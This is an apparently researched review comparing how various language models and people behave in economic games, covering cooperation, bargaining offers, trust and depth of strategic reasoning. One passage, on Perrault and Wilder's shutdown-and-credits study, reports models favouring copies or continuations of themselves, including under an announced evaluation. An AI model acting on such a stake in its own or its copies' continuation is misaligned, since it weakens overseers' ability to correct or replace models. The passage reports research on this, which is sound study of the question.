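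The finding about Gemini did not hold in this experiment. In de Melo and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 cooperated in 46 of 60 last rounds with generous partners who had a good reputation or none, whereas in Affonso's, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in a last round. The difference might be due to the experiments' different payoffs, cover stories or lengths, or to de Melo and colleagues asking the newer models to explain each choice.

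Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had similar cooperation rates over all 20 rounds (56.7%, 54.4% and 52.3%), although they differed in the last round. The older models in the same experiment were further apart, at 56.8% for Claude 3.5 and 42.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 cooperated more than GPT-4o, which is another reason not to generalise from the fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models.

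### How models respond to a partner

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated in the previous round, and how often it cooperated after its partner defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
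| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 14.3% | 22.2% |

For most of the models, cooperation depends heavily on whether the partner cooperated. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever the partner does. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more after its partner defects than after its partner cooperates, so a partner could do well by defecting against it.

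From these rates, Affonso sorts the models into types. Claude Opus 4.6 is a "strict reciprocator", close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models are "grudge-holders", close to grim trigger. The evidence for this distinction is thin. Neither tit-for-tat nor grim trigger cooperates immediately after a defection, so a rate near zero fits both. The two strategies differ in what they do once the partner starts cooperating again, which neither column isolates. The types are also separated by a cut-off at 3%, although Gemini 3 Pro, at 2.8%, cooperated after about five of 181 defections, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 4.1%, after about seven of 172. GPT-4.1 falls below the cut-off too, yet the results table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

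The rates are more useful for showing how far a model's average depends on its opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time overall and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%, and Affonso takes this gap as a sign that cooperation increases with capability at Anthropic. But Haiku's partners had cooperated before only 50% of its decisions, compared with 72% for Opus. Haiku cooperates 68.5% of the time after cooperation and 5.1% after defection. With partners as cooperative as those of Opus, the same habits would produce

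0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

after the first round, instead of about 37%. The corresponding figure for Opus is 68%. Different partners could therefore explain almost half of the gap. This is only a rough estimate, because a partner's behaviour depends partly on how the model has treated it.

Affonso reports no human figures for these responses, but de Melo and colleagues compared models with people on a related measure, the share of variation in cooperation explained by a partner's scripted behaviour once other factors are set aside. The share was 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.86 for Gemini 3 and 0.69 for GPT-5.2, but only 0.18 for people. Models react to a partner's behaviour far more uniformly than people do. Part of the gap in shares arises because people vary a great deal among themselves, which leaves a smaller share for any one factor.

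### A human average without a human pattern

A model can come close to the average human cooperation rate and still behave differently from people over the course of a game, as two of Affonso's models did. DeepSeek R1 cooperated in 36.6% of rounds, almost the same as the 37% for people in one-shot games. But its rate stayed roughly flat from the first round to the last, while human cooperation declines in games of known length. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 35.7%. Its rate did decline, from 62.5% in the first round to 30.4% in the ninth, but it then stopped cooperating altogether, when some people would have continued.

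Bin Tareaf compared small open-weight models with people in a public goods game. People typically begin by contributing about half of their tokens and end near 15%. Eight of the eleven models with enough data began within 10 percentage points of the human level, but none ended that close to it. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. A simple program that contributes when others do reproduced the human decline, with its contributions falling from 48% to 7%.

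The models matched people even less closely in the prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf took 20 to 50% as the normal range of average cooperation in human studies, and none of the twelve models fell within it. Ten cooperated at least 73% of the time and two at most 7%. A small learning program that repeats choices that scored well before cooperated 42% of the time.

### When nobody knows which round is last

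In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) removed the known last round by giving each match a fixed probability of ending after every round. They ran seven tournaments in which closed models played against each other and against fixed strategies. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next. In the prompt, they gave the models the probability of ending and instructed them to maximise their total score.

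The chance that the game ends after each round determines whether a selfish player can gain by cooperating. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. At the standard payoffs, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 in the current round, but then 1 instead of 3 in every later round, because both players defect from then on. Defecting therefore gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round, so a selfish player should defect if they expect less than one further round. The expected number of further rounds is about 9 when the chance of ending is 10%, 3 when it is 25% and a third when it is 75%.

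| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices closely followed self-interest. GPT-4o Mini cooperated most when there was the least reason to. One of its explanations included the 75% chance of the game ending but still justified cooperation as a way to build trust. In that tournament, Gemini came to make up most of the population, and GPT-4o Mini disappeared after two phases.

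Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini all cooperated more than 92% of the time in one tournament, but they reacted differently to betrayal. After cooperating with a partner who defected, Claude cooperated again 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such patterns "strategic fingerprints", but the patterns change with the opponents. In an earlier tournament with the same 10% chance of ending and mostly fixed strategies, GPT-4o Mini cooperated after a betrayal only 15.5% of the time.

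No people took part, so the tournaments show that the models differ but not which of them plays more like a person. Each tournament also ran only once, with one or two models per company.

Affonso tested two of the same models, which allows a rare comparison between studies. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 50.3%. In the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, both cooperated more than 85% of the time. The ranking was the same, but the gap between the models was 22 percentage points in Affonso's study and about 2 in the tournament. Each model's own rate differed between the studies by more than 22 points, so for these two models the set-up made more difference than the company. The games, the opponents and the uncertainty about the ending all differed between the studies.

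### Strategies written in advance

A model may also behave differently when it plans a whole game instead of choosing each move. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four closed models to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated dilemma. The models then turned these strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. In a simulation, successful attitudes spread through a population of 12 until only one attitude remained.

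By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model. After it criticised and revised its strategies, the cooperative ones took over in 70% of simulations, compared with 39 to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models. But a takeover by cooperators may only mean that the model wrote weak aggressive strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones, the worst result of the four models. In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 Mini was the least cooperative model when judged by its neutral strategies, which are perhaps the closest to its default behaviour. These cooperated with one another 88% of the time, while those of the other three models almost always did.

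### Newer models

Models released since Affonso's study still differ, at least in a task about sharing resources. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed three of them in a fictional environment where each model earns credits to pay its running costs and shuts down if the credits run out. Each model chose between options that gave different amounts to itself and to another model.

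Claude Fable 5.1 gave equal weight to its own credits and those of nearly any other model. It usually accepted its own shutdown to keep the other model running. GPT-5.6 Sol gave equal weight to the other model's credits only if the prompt described that model as its continuation, a copy of itself or a model with similar goals. The open-weight GLM 5.3 behaved much like GPT-5.6 Sol.

The differences between models depended on how the task was described. When the prompt announced a repeated evaluation, scored by the average credits a model obtained, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself over other models. Perrault and Wilder conclude that current models' dispositions in this area are not very stable, and they expect that results from one setting will not reliably predict results in another. Their study had no human participants,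 and it is unclear what human behaviour would be the right comparison for a model's choice about a copy of itself.

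## Do models share and accept money as people do?

Models differ about as much in how they divide money as in how often they cooperate. In the ultimatum game, people usually offer about 40% of the money, while models' average offers range from 2% to 68%, depending on the model and the study.

### Mostly even splits in 2024

Xie and colleagues made an early comparison of different companies' models, using versions from July 2024. The five flagships they tested were three closed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. Each model played each game 50 times, and the researchers compared its choices with those of the MobLab players.

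People chose many different amounts, while each model's choices were concentrated on a few. Most models gave away half of the $100 in the dictator game and offered half in the ultimatum game. As investors in the trust game, most sent about half of their money, whereas a large share of people sent all of it. As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return $100 out of the $150 that a $50 investment produces. This amount covers the original stake plus half of the profit and is two-thirds of the tripled sum, while people return about 37% on average.

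The models were often closer to one another than to people. Across all the games in the study, the Wasserstein distance between Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 was 4.5, while each was more than 20 from the human data. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception. Its distance from every other flagship model was about 20 or more, partly because it made many offers of $90 or more in the ultimatum game.

### Generosity or caution?

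Comparing a player's ultimatum and dictator offers helps to separate caution from generosity. Suppose that responders always accept $40 out of $100 but accept $20 only half the time. A selfish proposer offers $40, which earns $60, rather than $20, which earns $40 on average. The same player gives nothing in the dictator game, where the responder cannot refuse, whereas a proposer who considers $40 fair gives $40 in both games.

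The gap between ultimatum and dictator offers is less informative for a player who gives half in the dictator game. Offering half avoids almost any rejection, so a generous player who also thinks strategically has no reason to offer more in the ultimatum game. The even splits of 2024 therefore don't prove that the models overlooked the responder's power to reject. Offering less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game is harder to justify, because the lower offer risks rejection and is no fairer.

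In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games through APIs. All except DeepSeek-R1 are closed. The human baseline is an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran in villages in northeast India, where 458 proposers divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. The models received the same instructions, plus an opening request to respond as if human and a statement of how much money they already had. Polachek and colleagues adapted the instructions for the dictator game, added a stake of 200,000 rupees, and collected 150 answers for each combination of game, stake and wealth.

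| Model | Dictator: average share given | Ultimatum: average share offered | Change in ultimatum offer after a second request to respond as a human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 0% | 4% | +7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% | −6.7 |
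| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% | +5.1 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% | +30.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% | +3.4 |
| People | no data | 19% | no data |

The averages cover the four stakes that people also faced, and the regression estimates in the last column cover all five. Two of the model names are uncertain because the study's text refers to GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but its list of API identifiers has GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

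Only the first five models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse, than they gave in the dictator game, where the receiver has no say (GPT-3.5 Turbo did so at every stake but the highest). Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five fail to distinguish the two games. Kimi K1.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave 37% in the dictator game and offered 6% in the ultimatum game.

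The instructions suggest another explanation. Andersen and colleagues included the backward-induction argument for offering the minimum so that responders would face some low offers. The dictator version also recommends giving the minimum, but its argument is much shorter. A model that finds the longer argument more persuasive will offer less in the ultimatum game, even if it has understood the veto. Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fully fit either group. At 2,000 rupees, it offered 40% in the ultimatum game and gave 20% in the dictator game, but at the other stakes it gave more as dictator.

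The same argument explains why the villagers' average offer was only 19%, about half the usual 40%. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than the villagers at every stake. Their averages, from 34% to 45%, are close to the usual figure, so these models may have been less swayed by the instructions than the villagers were, rather than more generous in general. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less than the villagers at every stake. The other four models offered more at some stakes and less at others.

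People offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, from 24% at 20 rupees to 12% at 20,000, although only 24 proposers faced the largest sum. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell steadily, and it started at 6%. Opus 4.1 offered 37% of 200 rupees but 8% of 2,000. Sonnet 4.5 offered exactly 40% every time at both of those stakes and exactly 30% every time at 20,000. Existing wealth did not significantly change people's offers, but it lowered those of GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 by about 15 percentage points.

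### Asking twice for a human answer

Every prompt in the study began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. In a second version of the ultimatum game, Polachek and colleagues repeated this request just before the model answered. The repetition added no information, but it drastically changed some models' offers. Opus 4.1's average offer across all five stakes rose from 19% to about 39%.

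Whether this made Opus 4.1 more humanlike depends on the comparison group, because its offers moved away from those of people who had read the same instructions and towards the 40% that people offer in most other experiments. Polachek and colleagues interpret the effect as sensitivity to wording, not as an ability to take account of how people behave. Another possibility is that the repeated request makes a model rely more on what it has learned about typical human offers and less on the argument in the instructions.

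DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows that a model can cite data on how people play without playing that way. In one example with 20 rupees, the reasoning noted that proposers in experiments often offer 30 to 40%, then switched between several amounts before ending on 5 rupees (25%). The model's most common offer in the ultimatum game was 1 rupee.

### Offers from 7.5% to 67.9%

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to divide sums of $10 to $10,000, without asking them to act like people. The models either played for themselves or advised a human user, and the responder was either a person or another AI. Five of the models are open-weight and ran on an ordinary laptop. The only closed model, GPT-5 mini, made the lowest offers.

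| Model | Average offer | Change per tenfold rise in stakes (points) | Change if the responder is human (points) | Change if the model advises a person (points) | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (closed) | 7.5% | +0.1 | +6.8 | −10.2 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 | −1.1 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1% | −4.8 | +27.2 | −12.8 | 16.5% |
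| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −6.0 | −1.8 | −71.6 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 | +0.9 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −15.6 | +12.9 | −5.3 | 36.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B's average offer looks the most human, but it combines two kinds of offer that are both very unlike people's. With $10 to divide, the model offered about 92% when it played for itself and advised people to offer about 20%. Four of the six models offered less as the stakes rose, as the villagers in India did. Gemma 3 offered more, and GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed.

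GPT-5 mini's advice shows how the textbook answer can fail against people. The model offered a human responder about 18% when it played for itself, but recommended offering only about 3 to 4% when it advised a person who faced another person. If human responders refuse anything below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, a proposer who followed this advice would forfeit about 92% of the money they could have earned.

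The over-generous offers are harder to explain. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that RLHF made some of the models too polite, but they did not test this by comparing base models with tuned versions. Many of the models' own explanations point instead to a fear of rejection, with a large offer as the way to avoid it. In one case, Mistral 7B advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, but if these explanations are accurate, the offers reflect excessive caution rather than altruism. The study did not include a dictator game, which would help distinguish the two.

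Some of the extreme offers might be misunderstandings. In the question, "distribute" means splitting the whole sum between two players, but in the required answer format it refers to the part given away. A small model could therefore enter the full amount by mistake. This can't account for every case, because in the Mistral explanation $9 clearly goes to the other side.

### Why do consumer assistants look more human?

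In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Each assistant's average offer was between 30% and 47%, close to the human average. None showed the extremes that Araujo and Uhlig had found.

The two studies tested different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Most of Araujo and Uhlig's were small open-weight models, and GPT-5 mini is one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Gu tested the assistants that companies offer to the public. Model tier is therefore one possible explanation for the difference, and the API studies provide some support for it. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 all offered between 37% and 45% in the study by Polachek and colleagues, and most of the 2024 flagships offered half. Large models can evidently make moderate offers outside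 a consumer product. But tier doesn't explain everything, since Opus 4.1 averaged 20% through the API and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 2%.

Wording can also produce extremes. Gemini 1.5 Pro made its offers of $90 or more in Xie and colleagues' study, but Polachek and colleagues found that the same or nearly the same version offered almost nothing. The prompts differed in many ways, including the argument for low offers. Some of the 2024 answers may also have given the amount to keep instead of the amount to offer, which would make the two results much more alike. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested this sensitivity more systematically by changing the descriptions of seven economic tasks, including the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, without changing the payoffs. Rules fitted to a model's choices under some descriptions often predicted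 its choices worse under another. Four of the five models were open-weight, and the fifth was GPT-4.1 Nano, a small closed model.

Gu kept the same stakes and the same combinations of human and AI players as Araujo and Uhlig, so different basic questions are unlikely to explain the whole conflict. The setup around the questions may matter more. Araujo and Uhlig used a system prompt that required a reason and two amounts in a fixed format, and they limited most answers to 200 tokens. In a consumer product, the company adds its own system prompt, which may call for a friendly or balanced tone. The product may also supply stored information about the user or choose which version of a model replies.

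Neither study can measure the effect of these hidden additions. Researchers would need to ask the same version of a model the same questions through both the product and the API. Until then, model tier seems the most likely main cause, but the evidence for it is indirect.

Gu attributes the moderate offers to alignment tuning, arguing that repeated rounds of RLHF lead models to behave as if they were human. Araujo and Uhlig, however, attribute offers far above the human average to RLHF. RLHF might have different effects at different companies, which could reconcile the two explanations, but neither study tested its effect.

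The assistants also offered 4 to 25 percentage points more when the responder was human rather than an AI, which Gu takes as further evidence of a human identity. But *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) found that people mostly played the ultimatum game the same way against humans and algorithms. They were more willing to give up money only when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. By this standard, the assistants respond more than people do to whether their partner is human, although their average offers are human-like. DeepSeek-R1 32B and Gemma 3, whose offers changed by more than 20 points in opposite directions, are even less like people.

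### Which models turn money down?

Human responders often reject offers below 20 to 30% of the money. Most of the models Araujo and Uhlig tested would accept less. When asked for the lowest share they would accept, GPT-5 mini gave an average of 0.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 32B gave 10 to 17%. Accepting such low offers suits a selfish player in a single game, but it would be a poor policy for a firm's negotiating agent if its partners could learn about it.

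Two small open-weight models required a larger share than people usually do. Mistral 7B's minimum averaged 46.7%, so it would refuse the typical human offer of 40%. Llama 3.2 3B's minimum averaged 36.3% but depended heavily on who was involved. At $10, it was more than half whenever a person was on either side, but only about 14% when the model played for itself against another AI. Among the 2024 flagships, Llama 3.1 405B accepted nothing less than an even split.

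People reject low offers less often when the stakes are high, because refusing costs them more. All five of Gu's consumer assistants also set lower minimums as the stakes rose. Only three of Araujo and Uhlig's six models did, and Llama 3.3 70B raised its minimum. Gu's assistants also set the minimum 11 to 26 points higher when acting for a person than when acting for themselves. A firm that tests its agent playing for itself could therefore misjudge how it will bargain for a customer.

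*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presented models with actual offers instead of asking for the minimum they would accept. The offers covered every split of several sums that gave the responder less than half. Before making the offers, the researchers induced an emotion through the prompt or by steering the model in other ways. Most models rejected more unfair offers under sadness or disgust than in a neutral state, as people had done in earlier experiments. The researchers note that these effects are well documented, so the models may have learned them from their training data.

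*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025) examines how "dark" personality traits affect models' play in the ultimatum game, and attributes the patterns to the prompts rather than to real motives. Some models changed their behaviour with the assigned traits, while others were extreme or hardly varied. A shift in the human direction doesn't show that a model rejects offers as often as people do. None of these studies compares how often the current closed models and people refuse the same offers, so the stated minimums are the best available guide. They suggest that GPT-5 mini would accept much lower offers than a person would, but they don't support a general claim about commercial models.

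### Trust and the expectation of a return

An investor in the trust game may send money out of generosity or because they expect to get it back. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied this expectation in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*. They asked 20 closed and open-weight models to imagine being a behavioural economist, showed them five past exchanges, and asked what fraction of the money the next recipient would return. They used each answer to generate five new exchanges, showed those to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. By the end, the starting examples had little influence, and the answers reflected what the model expects by default.

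GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the distribution of what people actually return, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that people would return less than they do. Predictions from the open-weight models Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B had two separate peaks, as would happen if there were two kinds of people.

These results are mainly about prediction. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play as the second player and tested whether its own expectations about people could predict how much it returned. Those expectations predicted its returns slightly better than the human averages did, with a typical error of 0.119 against 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is too small to show that GPT-4.1 bases its play on its own expectations.

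*Social Priors* (2026) separates expectations from other motives by replacing the second player with a random device. It compared altered models with prosocial and antisocial leanings, not the products that companies sell. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the partner returned money, the antisocial versions sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. The prosocial versions sent about $8.60 to both. When the same record came from the random device, the two kinds of model sent $8.90 and $9.00. The gap between them therefore seems to depend on what they expect of people, not on how they interpret the amounts in the record.

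## Do models reason about opponents as deeply as people?

Whether a model reasons about its opponents more or less deeply than people do depends on both the game and the model. In a 2024 experiment with a little-known money game, most models stopped two or three steps of reasoning short of the most common human choice. In the beauty contest, newer models usually reasoned further than people, and the strongest models of 2025 did better than people at rock-paper-scissors. Reasoning further than people does not make a model more humanlike, and the model does not always earn more when playing against them.

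### Asking for one shekel less

In the 11-20 money request game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. A level-0 player gives no thought to the other player and asks for 20. A level-1 player expects a request of 20 and asks for 19, a level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and each further level lowers the request by one.

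In equilibrium, both players choose their requests at random with particular probabilities, because with any pair of fixed requests at least one player could gain by changing theirs. A request of 20 always pays 20, so every other request the players sometimes make must also pay 20 on average. Asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the probability that the other player asks for 20, so that probability must be 5%. The same reasoning gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

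Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012 with an experiment on 108 people. The last column below shows what each request would earn on average against those people.

| Request | Level | People | Equilibrium | Average earnings against these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
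| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13% | 0% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

The most common human choice, 17, was also the most profitable one.

Gao and colleagues gave the game to eight models between February and April 2024, with 1,000 separate sessions for each. Four were closed models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet), and four were open-weight Llama models. Most models usually asked for 19 or 20. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time. Against the 2012 players, that would have earned it almost 3 shekels less on average than asking for 17.

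GPT-3.5 was the exception, with requests that averaged 15.5 and varied more than people's. Its explanations suggest that these low requests came from confusion rather than the deeper reasoning they would normally indicate. For example, when it requested 12, it often wrote that 12 plus the bonus was the most it could receive, although a request for 19 can pay 39. Both Claude models sometimes wrote as if the bonus went to the higher request. The size of a request is therefore not enough to determine how many steps of reasoning a model took.

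None of the eight models came close to the human distribution. The published Jensen-Shannon divergences use natural logarithms, so their maximum is 0.69. Rescaled to a maximum of 1, they range from 0.57 for Llama 3 8B, the closest, to 0.81 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. GPT-3.5 was closer than GPT-4, and Llama 3 8B was closer than Llama 3 70B.

When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment six months later, in October 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet's average request had dropped from 19.99 to 19.03. The model had gone from almost always playing level 0 to almost always playing level 1.

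### New rules, new wording and worked examples

Two variants of the game test whether models respond to rule changes as people do. In the costless version, 20 still pays 20, but every lower request pays 17 plus any bonus, so going from 19 to 18 costs nothing. People's choices hardly changed. GPT-4 also kept choosing 19, although the explanation it generated for that choice in the original game was loss aversion, which gives no reason to stop at 19 in this version. GPT-3.5's requests had been widely spread in the original game, but here they were all 19.

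In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. This draws attention to 20 as a starting point, and people responded by choosing 19 more often and reasoning less deeply overall. *General Social Agents* (2025) notes that the equilibrium is the same as in the basic game, so someone who had worked it out would have no reason to change. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change, but they had not been playing the equilibrium in the basic game either. Claude 3 Sonnet moved towards 19, as people did. It had been asking for 20, so this was a step deeper, whereas most people who moved to 19 were taking fewer steps than before.

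The language of the prompt changed the models' choices even when the rules were the same. GPT-4's requests were 19 in English and almost always 20 in Chinese. GPT-3.5's averaged 15.5 in English, 17.5 in Chinese and 18.1 in German. Telling GPT-4 to be a rational player or a human player had no effect. With GPT-3.5, both instructions gave an average of about 15.3 with much less spread, so telling it to be human made its choices less varied than people's. Gao and colleagues gave the models the demographic details of 143 Americans who had played the game, but this did not make the answers more human either.

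Worked examples strongly affected the models' answers, but not in the intended way. After seeing three examples with requests of 18, 19 and 20, Claude 3 Opus averaged 17.1. After examples with 11, 12 and 13, it averaged 13.9, and GPT-3.5 answered 14 every time. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models copy the examples. The models may instead be continuing the pattern, since 17 and 14 would extend the two sequences.

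The researchers then let GPT-4 look up the 2012 article, which reports what people chose. GPT-4's divergence from people fell from 0.73 to 0.19, which was still statistically significant. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 108 choices in the published proportions reduced its divergence to 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. But the researchers tested GPT-4o against the same data it had just learned, so the result does not show that it would play a new game as people do. Centaur, the open-weight model trained on many psychology experiments, scored 0.29 without this fine-tuning.

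### Guessing lower than people do

In the beauty contest, where players try to guess two-thirds of the group's average, the models differed from people in the opposite direction. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 16 scenarios from five earlier human studies and collected 50 answers to each from five models. Four of the models are closed, and Llama 4 Maverick is open-weight. The researchers described the opponents and told the model that it had the same skills and education as those opponents.

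The table shows the average guess in three of the scenarios, all with 18 players. The "best reply" column gives the guess that would equal the target if the other 17 players guessed the human average.

| | Undergraduates | First-year economics students | Conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Best reply to people | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
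| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

In the six scenarios with published human averages, the models guessed lower than people in 28 of 30 comparisons. Both exceptions were OpenAI models playing against the conference audience. Against undergraduates, GPT-4o's average corresponds to about level 2, while the human average is below level 1.

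Guesses closer to the equilibrium of 0 were sometimes worse. Llama 4 Maverick guessed closest to 0 and missed the best reply to undergraduates by 21 points. GPT-4o mini, whose average guess was closest to the human average, missed it by less than 2. Against the other two groups, GPT-4o came closest to the human average, but Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to the best reply.

All five models adjusted their guesses to the description of their opponents. In a game where the target was half the average guess, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.1 against people described as scoring high on a test of reflective thinking and 16.6 against people described as scoring low. People who score high on that test also guess lower. But the prompt described the model as having the same abilities as its opponents, so it is unclear whether Gemini was imitating people like them or trying to beat them.

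When only two people play, the lower number always wins, so a guess of 0 can never lose. If the guesses are 10 and 40, for example, two-thirds of the average is about 17, which is closer to 10. In the human study behind these scenarios, 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose 0. GPT-4o sorted the 500 explanations that the five models gave for their two-player guesses and found none that made the argument that 0 can't lose. Llama 4 Maverick's guesses still averaged 0.9 against a conference audience, so it usually found the right number without giving this reason.

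Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of different sizes in the standard game against undergraduates. The average guess was 53.0 with 1 billion parameters, 38.7 with 3 billion, 42.5 with 8 billion, 34.1 with 70 billion and 17.7 with 405 billion. They conclude that larger models are more sophisticated. This holds in most scenarios, but when the opponents were three-player groups of angry people, guesses rose with size, from 25.9 to 39.6. The 3-billion and 70-billion models both came within 3 points of the human average of 36.7. They probably did so in different ways, since a small model that picks numbers almost at random also averages near the middle of the range.

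An earlier study, *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (2024), found the opposite of the main result. Its models played at levels between 0 and 1, below the human results. Those models were older and played against one another, so both findings can be correct.

The human average that models are compared with also varies. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), people suggested 36.6 on average, compared with 43.9 in an earlier experiment of the same kind. The paper attributes the difference to which groups the participants came from. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people choose lower numbers against language models than against other people. A model that matched the average for people playing each other would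 therefore still choose higher numbers than people who knew they were playing against it.

### Finding patterns in 300 rounds

Repeated play shows whether a player can learn how a particular opponent behaves, whereas a single guess shows what the player expects of strangers. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment of Wang and colleagues, each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 programs, making 90,000 choices in all. Some programs usually chose their next move by a fixed rule based on the last few moves, and others looked for patterns in their opponent's moves and exploited them. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

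The closed models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the fixed-rule programs. Much of their advantage came from finding the simpler patterns sooner, though people eventually reached a similar win rate. The models also did better against two of the harder programs, against which people won about as often as they would by playing randomly. Neither people nor models could beat the most complex fixed-rule program. OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on, possibly because it could not use a long record of moves.

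The short programs that Wang and colleagues fitted to each player's moves help to explain the difference. In almost all of them, the player learns which moves have worked well after each combination of previous moves. The programs differ more in how they track the opponent. The one fitted to human play counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The Gemini programs keep a table of how often one move follows another, and the GPT-5.1 program keeps a larger table.

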